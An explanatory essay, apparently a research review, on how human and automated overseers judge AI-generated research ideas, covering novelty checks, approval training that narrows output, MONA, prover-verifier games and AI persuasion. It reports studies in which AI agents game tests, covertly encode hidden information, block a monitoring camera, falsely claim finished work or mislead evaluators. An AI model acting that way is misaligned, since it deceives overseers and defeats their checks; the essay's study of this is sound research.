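ClaimNov breaks a proposal into claims before judging it. A model lists the main claims, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource such as a dataset, or a result. For each claim, ClaimNov finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers. A model then grades how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for complete coverage.

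The check turns the grades into fractions, from 0 for a grade of 1 to 1 for a grade of 5, and averages them. The best match counts most, and each further match counts half as much as the one before it. Suppose a contribution had only three matches, with grades of 4, 3 and 1. The fractions would be 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the average would be (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/1.75, or about 0.57. The contribution would get a novelty score of 0.43. (The real check normally compares ten or more matches.)

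A stronger model makes the final decision after reading the whole list of contributions, matches and grades. It judges whether any one earlier paper does substantially what the proposal does, with the same core problem and core approach. It is instructed to pass a proposal that builds on earlier work without duplicating it.

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. When the final model read the eight most similar abstracts instead of the list, it rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later realized, up from 1.5%. When the team rejected a proposal if any one similar paper was judged to establish its central claim, the rate was 56.8%. So breaking a proposal into claims helps only if one already established claim isn't enough to reject it.

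Most new ideas contain old ones, so it matters how automated checks treat a mix of the two. Paper 412, for example, would take much of its account of lying from philosophers. One test used 100 proposals that each combined an idea that was later realized with a contribution from an existing paper. ClaimNov kept 91 of them, CoI-Agent kept 76, AI Scientist v1 kept 18, and the Si filter kept none.

The team made a similar comparison with human decisions on older conference submissions, collecting cases in which a reviewer had complained that one contribution was already known. The conference had accepted 62 of these papers anyway, evidently because it did not consider one known contribution reason enough to reject a paper. When the 62 were rewritten as proposals, 3% failed ClaimNov, but 53% failed AI Scientist v1 and 81% failed the Si filter.

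### What people found when they read the ideas

A model had decided which ideas counted as later-realized, so the team had people check a sample. Annotators compared 45 of the ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers, with one person checking each idea. They confirmed only 28 as new and judged that an earlier paper had already done substantially the same thing as each of the other 17. The sample deliberately included 20 doubtful cases, but correcting for this hardly changes the result, and the team estimates that about 60% of all 400 ideas were new.

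The false-alarm rates in the first table therefore mix mistakes with correct rejections. The audit allows a rough separation.

| Check | Rejected, of 28 ideas confirmed as new | Rejected, of 17 ideas judged already done |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 27 | 17 |
| Si filter | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 14 | 10 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenNovelty-style | 8 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |

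The Si filter rejected 24 of the 28 ideas that people had confirmed as new, and AI Scientist v1 rejected 11, so both checks still look harsh. But ClaimNov also looks less impressive than before, because it let through all 17 ideas that annotators thought somebody had already done.

The annotators also judged another 15 ideas, which a model had matched to an existing paper, and agreed that nine were already done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of the nine. The same final model without the list of claims rejected seven, along with three of the six that the annotators thought were new. ClaimNov seems very good at recognizing a disguised version of a single paper and much weaker when an idea overlaps more loosely with earlier work. Its low false-alarm rate is probably due in part to accepting most generated ideas. Liu and colleagues show that some checks balance the two mistakes far better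 than others, but a check that rejects few new ideas still tends to accept old ones.

The team acknowledges another weakness in the test. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the ideas and the disguises and was also the final judge in nearly every check. Models may judge their own writing differently from writing by others.

### A few months of hindsight

The later record in this study covers March to October 2026 at most. Ideas that researchers publish within seven months are mostly ones the field was ready for, and some of the researchers must have been working on them before the cutoff. Each of the 400 ideas also began from a popular paper with at least 50 recent citations. Simple steps connect most of the ideas to accepted knowledge, so few would count as premature by Stent's standard.

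A test with such a short window would have missed Avery's result on DNA, which biologists took up widely only eight years after he published it. It must miss some modern ideas too. Of the 3,000 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 wrote, 2,593 did not qualify. Some were unoriginal and many were probably bad, but a few may have been ahead of the field. The method cannot separate these from the bad ones because nobody had published either kind. The test set therefore leaves out the ideas most at risk of premature dismissal. Publication is also a weak sign of merit, since a later paper that establishes one of an idea's contributions may be poor or unimportant.

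The results still bear on ideas that are harder to understand. Several checks rejected a large share of new ideas that any specialist could have understood, so difficulty doesn't explain those rejections. The checks probably wouldn't treat stranger ideas better, unless the ideas were unlike anything in the literature. A novelty check might pass those easily, which would leave the decision to whoever judges merit.

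### Two papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked people well placed to understand the work to review papers written by AI agents. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet published them, and gave each paper's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

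David Africa, of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a score of 2 out of 6, a rejection, to the agent's paper on whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, gave 1 out of 6, a strong rejection, to the other paper, on how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data.

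The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they could easily have disliked a different approach. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He was objecting that it didn't resemble his team's paper, which is similar to the preference that Bao and colleagues measured.

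However, the main objections do not depend on the reviewers' tastes. Nguyen's agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The failure of a few signals doesn't show that all of them would fail, and a reader can see this without knowing the field.

Africa's agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting cheerful words from a list. Africa pointed out that a model could score well by picking up the vocabulary and little else. He also objected that the agent had hand-picked its five traits and that its results did not extend when it tried ten.

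He gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark, and credited it with one unexpected finding. He marked it down for quality and clarity. Given these scores, he probably wasn't biased against unfamiliar ideas.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. One wrote that a null result over six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's point. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers were bad, these rejections don't show whether the tool recognizes quality or rejects everything, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

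The flaws look real, and the rejections were probably correct. They show that experts can catch unsound AI work when it rests on experiments and the experts know the question well, though this evidence comes from only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems.

Before either reviewer saw anything, the agents had dropped their own first hypotheses after getting weak results on small or artificial datasets. Both reviewers thought those hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. Africa observed that his agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

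Nobody has shown that the discarded hypotheses would have worked. If some would have, the agents' mistake was closer to carelessness than to premature dismissal, since they had the concepts and the budget to run a larger test. But the laboratory would still have lost a better idea, and an overseer who read only the finished paper would not know that the AI had it on the first day.

### How human reviewers treat novelty

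Human peer review is inconsistent even when novelty is not the issue. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014, and did so again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, then about 125 of the 750 that one committee rejects, or one in six, would have been accepted by the other. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 375 papers, so the real ones do share some judgement. Many of the disputed papers must be borderline, and the experiment doesn't show whether unusual papers fare worse than others.

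Research on this question is mixed. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel medical grant proposals. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) found that highly novel papers take longer to gain recognition but are more likely to end up among the most cited. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals and found that the journals had rejected some that later became highly cited. But *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined submissions to 49 journals and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted.

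These findings may not conflict. A grant evaluator reads a plan, while a journal reviewer reads a finished study with data. Data make a reader's impression much less noisy, so a strange manuscript with strong results can get a fair hearing when the same idea would not as a proposal. The scientists who rated AI hypotheses had less to go on than either group, since they saw only a hypothesis. The finding that they liked novelty once they had allowed for probability fits this explanation, because good data raise the probability of even very unusual claims.

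The studies also define novelty differently. Wang's and Teplitskiy's teams inferred it from unusual combinations of journals in a paper's reference list. Measures like this may miss the kind of novelty that causes premature dismissal, because a paper with an ordinary reference list can still require readers to give up a concept they rely on. They can also count a paper as novel even if it is easy to follow.

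Scientists who expect a hostile reception may never submit their strangest work, or may submit it only once the evidence is overwhelming. The novel manuscripts journals receive would then be better than novel work in general, so journals could favour them without valuing novelty itself. An AI that writes 1,000 papers on request doesn't hold back its strangest ones in this way.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether reviewers judged a manuscript correctly. A manuscript that one journal rejected and another published may have improved in between, so its later success doesn't show that the first journal misjudged the version it saw. And an idea that nobody took up because reviewers dismissed it has no citations.

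### The missing test on philosophy

The studies above all concern work that rests on data, or testable hypotheses. No comparable study of philosophy seems to exist. The nearest thing is a competition that was still open for entries in early October 2026. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI’s Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, set it up to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can inspect.

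Entrants may submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. An AI must have written most of each essay, and entrants must explain how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the first prize is $3,000. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce results at the end of January.

The competition should give a much better idea of how good AI philosophy can be, which would help in estimating how many sound papers a laboratory's pile is likely to contain. It is less suited to finding premature dismissals, because entrants choose which essays to send in and discard whatever seems hopeless before a professional philosopher reads anything. If an entrant's AI wrote the equivalent of paper 412, the entrant may well have dropped it for the same reason as the laboratory's reader. The entrants' accounts of their methods could help if they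 include how many drafts they threw away and why. There will also be no later verdicts to compare the judges' verdicts against.

The prediction market question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* describes a smaller test, planned for late 2025, with a feature the competition lacks. Three people who had studied philosophy would each read summaries, under a page long, of three ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that were new to them, along with one idea from an AI. They would then rank the four by how impressed they were.

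The exercise was meant to show how the AI's idea ranked, but the encyclopedia's ideas are useful too, because philosophers have already judged them worth knowing. If a reader new to one of them finds it unimpressive after a page, that is some evidence of how much a quick reading misses.

A larger version could mix ideas that philosophers were slow to value with ideas that seemed promising but failed, and count how many of each kind readers keep after twenty minutes. Comparing readers from different fields would show how much background matters. The test would work only for human overseers, because an automated judge was probably trained on the encyclopedia and might recognize the ideas.

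## What happens when the overseer's verdicts train the AI?

When developers use an overseer's verdicts for approval training, mistakenly rejecting a sound paper can lead the AI to write fewer papers like it. Even a laboratory that keeps every file would then have fewer sound ideas to recover.

### From a verdict to a habit

The most common form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes it in three steps, which the laboratory could apply to its honesty papers. First, staff compare thousands of pairs of papers and mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers then train a second AI, called a reward model, to imitate those choices. Finally, the original AI writes new papers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the original AI to make high-scoring papers more likely.

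The reward model gives each paper a score, r. Under the usual formula, the chance that a reader prefers paper A to paper B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 1 means 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the staff's choices as well as possible. They need it because an AI writes far more in training than people could read. (Bao and colleagues' small model of scientists' ratings could do this job for research ideas.)

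Suppose paper 412, on honesty across thousands of copies, loses to a paper on white lies. The reward model learns which features are common in losing papers, and these may include any mention of copies or of listeners as a group. It then gives low scores to other papers with those features, though no staff member has read them, and the next update makes the AI less likely to write such papers. Even a paper that was never scored can become less likely, because the probabilities of everything the AI might write must add up to one.

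Developers usually subtract a penalty, with a weight β that they choose, when the AI moves far from its starting point. At the best balance between score and penalty, the AI writes each paper with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the paper's score from the reward model. Suppose the AI is equally likely to write A and B at first, and 60% of readers prefer A. With β at 1, the AI ends up writing A 60% of the time, matching the readers. With β at 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time, so the preference of the other 40% almost disappears even though the reward model's scores reflected it accurately. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reaches the same conclusion for conflicting preferences in general, and adds that training can make an AI use one of two synonyms nearly all the time when people hardly care which is used.

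### Repeating the selection

The model of the careful reader gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose that 10% of the AI's papers are of the unfamiliar kind, and that staff keep 1.3% of those and 13% of the familiar ones, as before. Suppose also that each round of training makes the AI write each kind in proportion to how many papers of that kind the staff kept. Of the first 1,000 papers, they keep on average 1.3 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 117 of the 900 familiar ones. Unfamiliar papers therefore make up about 1% of the next 1,000, and about 0.1% after a second round. Each round multiplies the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar papers by 1.3/13, or one tenth.

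The staff would probably think the training had worked. They keep about 118 of the first 1,000 papers and about 130 of the next 1,000, because the AI now sends them fewer papers they dislike. About one unfamiliar paper in 44 is excellent, with a merit above 2, so the first 1,000 papers contain about two excellent unfamiliar papers. After two rounds of training, the AI writes more than 40,000 papers for each excellent unfamiliar one.

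The result depends on the same assumptions as before. Each row of the table changes something for unfamiliar papers only, and familiar papers stay at 13%.

| Change | Unfamiliar papers kept at first | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Staff lower the bar to 0.5 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average merit is −0.5 and merit varies twice as widely | 14% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
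| Merit varies twice as widely | 24% | 10% | 17% | 27% |
| Reader takes impressions at face value | 33% | 10% | 22% | 41% |

Training exaggerates the readers' preference for or against unfamiliar papers. The credulous reader in the last row ends up with a pile in which two-fifths of the papers are unfamiliar, and most of those are weak.

In one respect the calculation understates the decline, because it assumes that the AI reproduces each kind of paper in proportion to the number staff keep. If staff kept 13% of familiar papers and 12% of unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar share would then fall only from 10% to 9.3% in a round. But developers normally train an AI to get the highest average reward, and an AI that did so perfectly would write only familiar papers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is why AI outputs narrow even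 when developers tune the training carefully. The calculation also leaves out the usual defences, which are a strong penalty for moving away from the starting point, a mixture of several rewards, and stopping early. A strong penalty would halt the decline above zero.

The calculation also leaves out other ways in which unfamiliar ideas could survive:

- Developers can add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for outputs unlike earlier ones. A bonus that ignores quality would also pay for nonsense.
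- AI systems also train on mathematics and code, where an odd approach earns a reward if it works. Some of that willingness may carry over to philosophy.
- Staff can ask for proposals that most philosophers would reject on sight. If the training has changed only what the AI tends to write, and left its abilities alone, a good prompt may bring the rare ideas back.

The staff may also lose the chance to improve. People who read many unfamiliar papers should get better at judging them, but after two rounds of AI training the staff would see only one unfamiliar paper in every 1,000.

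### What happened to variety in real models

Nobody seems to have measured whether approval training makes sound but strange ideas rarer. Researchers have measured a related quantity, how much an AI's answers to the same prompt differ.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All the models began as one base model, trained only to predict text. The team asked each copy for 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested political questions. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between the answers.

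One line of models learned to reason at length before answering, and another learned to answer directly. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100.

| Stage | Reasoning line | Direct line |
|---|---|---|
| Copying example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
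| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The preference training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It is the only stage that counts as approval training in the ordinary sense, but most of the diversity loss in both lines came earlier, when the models learned to copy examples. The reasoning line's examples came from only two other AI systems, and after copying them it had little variety left for preference training to remove. Another set of models skipped both stages, went straight to reinforcement learning, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

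The stories show how easily an overseer could miss the change. The base model's stories scored 6.9 on the team's measure of how many distinct answers each set of 16 contained, while the finished models' stories scored about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The reasoning line's vocabulary also became more varied as its meanings converged, so staff who skimmed 1,000 such papers might think the ideas varied widely. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains more generally that scores for single outputs cannot reveal this kind of narrowing, because each output really is good by the measure in use.

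Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity among only the correct answers for six sets of tasks with checkable answers. On tasks about following exact instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest of the drop came from models making fewer mistakes. Nobody can do this calculation for papers on honesty, because it requires knowing which papers are right.

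Earlier findings are mostly similar. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that variety in story writing fell most steeply at the preference stage. But Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-trained models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human writing it should match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

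These results support the calculation only loosely, because sixteen conventional essays can differ a good deal, and a model that wrote paper 412 every time would score zero for diversity. Karouzos and colleagues give some reason to doubt that staff could undo the narrowing just by using the AI differently. Switching off the reasoning restored almost no variety, and they cite evidence that more random sampling can't recover it either. Neither method involves asking a model outright for unusual ideas.

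### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Some training methods deliberately restrict an AI to what an overseer can understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed one called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") for AI agents that act over many steps. They wanted to stop agents from learning plans that score well by cheating in ways people can't detect.

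In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for each step based on its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow, so it can learn to take a step that looks pointless but pays off fifty steps later. MONA is "myopic" because it leaves out the later rewards. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer estimates how useful each step will be later, and the training adds that estimate to the step's reward. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

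The team tested this in three settings designed to encourage cheating. In one, an AI wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on thorough tests that the team had held back.

In another experiment, an AI had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from that summary. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the AI to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while with MONA it scored about as well as it could without that information. In a small grid game called Camera Dropbox, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training taught it to block a camera and push in two boxes.

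The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good plans if the overseer doesn't see their point. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be hard or impossible to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They meant it for later systems with abilities well beyond human ones, where a misunderstood plan could be disastrous.

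In the grid game, the team also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding random noise, much like the reader's error d. As the noise grew, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the intended task less consistently. Giving the agent credit for several steps restored its performance, but with too many steps it started cheating again.

An overseer could also check what a step leads to before approving it, so that an unexpected idea could be judged by its results. In the loan setting, the team tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the AI went on to make, and hidden hints about nationality came back. Evidence from outcomes would help sound but unexpected ideas win approval, but here it helped a cheat in the same way, and the overseer could not tell the two apart.

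Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested a trained overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original project's published data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to short training, which seems likely, since this agent had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has learned very little doesn't cheat either, so it remains unknown how much is lost by using a learned overseer.

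When the AI writes a paper in one go, MONA changes little, because the reward was already an overseer's opinion. It would matter more in a research project with many steps. Each step would have to look worthwhile at the time, so an idea that stays clumsy for months before it becomes useful would be rated poorly.

### Training an AI to be easy to check

Another approach lets an AI find its own answers but rewards it for explaining them in a way a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a strong model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became so hard to follow that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model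 outputs* (2024).

The team then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its early training. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trains on the new tricks, so the prover needs better ones next time. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had served as a judge in training.

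This clarity limited the gains in accuracy, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model they trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover at about 60% correct and the other model at about 80%. When they ran a similar game with smaller open models, the gap was wider, at 22.3% and 57.0%.

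Kim and Lee then trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and a second to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time and were correct 56.9% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They suspect that part of the original loss arose because the prover had no room to think before writing its proof.

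This is the more hopeful of the two methods for conceptual work, since an AI could reach paper 412's proposal in its own way and then look for an explanation an engineer can follow. But both versions need an answer key. The game rewards the helpful prover for being correct as well as convincing, because otherwise it would also reward convincing mistakes. Kim and Lee's rewriting model also needs a reference to stay faithful to, which in school mathematics is a number. Two people might disagree about whether a simplified version of paper 412 still contains its idea. If the reward depended only on the reader's acceptance, the rewriting model could learn to remove the new part because readers resist it.

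### Would training remove philosophical skill?

Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and philosophy, suggested in an online discussion that a model might learn to do good philosophy while learning to predict human text, then lose that skill when developers reward it for arguments that look good to users. He also thinks that people often can't recognize good philosophy, so users might not know how to bring the skill out even if it survived.

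The diversity results fit Dai's worry but don't confirm it, because none of them tests philosophical skill. They show that training after the base stage narrows what models write, and that preference training can contribute. Researchers could put the same questions to a model before and after approval training and have philosophers compare the answers. But the philosophers might favor whatever the training had rewarded, which is the mistake Dai expects people to make.

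Another participant in a related discussion proposed finding habits of reasoning that work well on questions with feedback, such as noticing how an argument can mislead. AI systems would then be taught to apply these habits where feedback is missing. Dai thought this could help, but that philosophical reasoning might partly be a different kind of thinking, in which case such training would miss something important.

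John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raised a different problem in an exchange with Carlsmith. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key concept. If the AI names one, the person can usually check whether it is right, but they can't check a reply that nothing is missing. Wentworth asked how developers who had trained an AI to produce conceptual insights that people could verify would know that it wasn't missing many others.

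Another commenter replied that developers might hope the training is thorough enough, or settle for an AI that raises the considerations it knows about and isn't much worse at this than human researchers. Wentworth answered that such a hope depends on an assumption nobody can verify, and that heavy reinforcement learning already tends to make systems game their rewards.

Carlsmith replied that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, the problem looks much the same in other fields. Developers who want an AI to suggest a more efficient design for a language model can test each suggestion, but they can't see the suggestions it fails to make. He wanted to know why alignment research would be harder than such work, and general pessimism about training did not explain that. Wentworth roughly agreed. If heavy training fails to make an AI good at conceptual work, he expects it to fail at ordinary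 science too, since science needs conceptual work. Carlsmith still expects alignment research to be harder, because people have trouble evaluating it.

Carlsmith's comparison seems right about insights that an AI never offers. It is less reassuring about insights that an AI offers and people reject, because Carlsmith and Wentworth were mainly discussing suggestions that people can evaluate once they see them. When a strange design works in a test, the result can be used to train the AI to propose more like it. Paper 412 has no such result, so the AI is trained only on the reader's doubt. Commercial pressure may lead developers to make AI good at whatever conceptual work ordinary science requires, as Wentworth expects, but it gives them less reason to correct a mistaken verdict about honesty.

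*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, discusses a broader objection that he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so if they train an AI on their own verdicts, the AI may repeat their bad opinions.

Clymer proposes grading how an AI forms its beliefs rather than whether graders agree with them. Graders would assess how it changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. The questions would be ones they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and not ones like gun control. Developers would then train several AI systems under slightly different conditions and have them debate important questions. The aim is an AI that reaches better conclusions than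 people would, even if it keeps some of their biases.

He would test the result on research that the AI hasn't seen, for instance by leaving alignment work from 2020 to 2025 out of its training and checking how much of that work the AI can rediscover. This would give a much longer record than Liu and colleagues had, but like their test, it would miss ideas that the field wrongly passed over.

Clymer names several ways the plan could fail. Good habits on questions that people can grade might not carry over to questions they can't. Graders' politics and preconceptions would still influence their grades. And if an AI cares mainly about approval or power, it may only appear to seek the truth, so developers would first have to rule out those motives.

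Clymer's proposal helps with premature dismissal only if graders can judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the plausibility of the conclusion. One commenter who disagreed with him noted that his reasons had changed a lot since an earlier conversation, but his conclusions had barely changed. The commenter joked that if Clymer were an AI, the verdict would be "Negative reward, probably a bad belief updating process." Clymer's reasoning may have been poor, or he may have found better reasons for a view that was already right. A grader who thinks the view is wrong will naturally suspect the reasoning. The reader who thought paper 412 had changed the subject would probably have graded the paper the same way.

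## Which costs more, missing an advance or crediting an unsound idea?

A laboratory could lose fewer sound ideas by approving more of what its AI writes, but it would also approve more bad papers. Some researchers think the bad papers are by far the greater danger. Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They consider AI agents that do alignment research, and assume throughout that the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

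### Errors that get past reviewers

In the plan they criticize, a laboratory develops a series of agents, each of which helps researchers work out how to align the next. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly working towards a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys that agent and has it help assess its successor, so an error in one round can carry over into the next.

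Much of this work consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Many are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses reliably. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and pick out two.

Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much they can conclude about alignment from the results.

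The other is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that the next agent is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher, even if nobody can find a mistake in any single paper. (The example is theirs, but the numbers are invented.)

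Human researchers make errors of both kinds too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch:

- Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test that it is being tested.
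- Some solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.
- Agents that share training data and internal weights will tend to share mistakes as well.
- Agents write a great deal, so there are more errors in total, and reviewers may hurry.

Current systems produce false results. When given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. The team says that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The prediction that other errors will be harder to catch is reasonable, but nobody has counted them yet.

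In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed, although psychology corrects itself less well because its hypotheses are harder to verify. A laboratory might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned AI, when it could be too late to correct the mistake. The main reason to be stricter here than elsewhere in science is that there is no safe way to learn from such mistakes.

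### Text that persuades beyond its merit

Strictness also makes more sense if AI text convinces people whether or not it is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with UK policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that the laboratory's staff give each paper.

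The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours on average. Knowing more about the issue protected people only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones.

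The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the team held it to messages as short and as slow as the debaters'. Under those limits, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views shifted, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

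In the same way, a paper on honesty that offers forty plausible considerations might impress a reader more than one that offers a single good argument. The comparison is limited, though, because the people in the study were online volunteers whom nobody had asked to check anything, and the team had told the AI to persuade them. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. But that fading would help a laboratory little, because its verdicts on papers take effect long before then.

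An older, widely cited experiment seemed to show that ordinary training on human approval teaches an AI to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 47% to 70% in another.

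Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions could not be answered from what was left, and the reward model never saw the stories. The AI therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not detect wrong answers. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They still think the general danger is real.

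Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique, and stands by its claim. The team said that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that it hid the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

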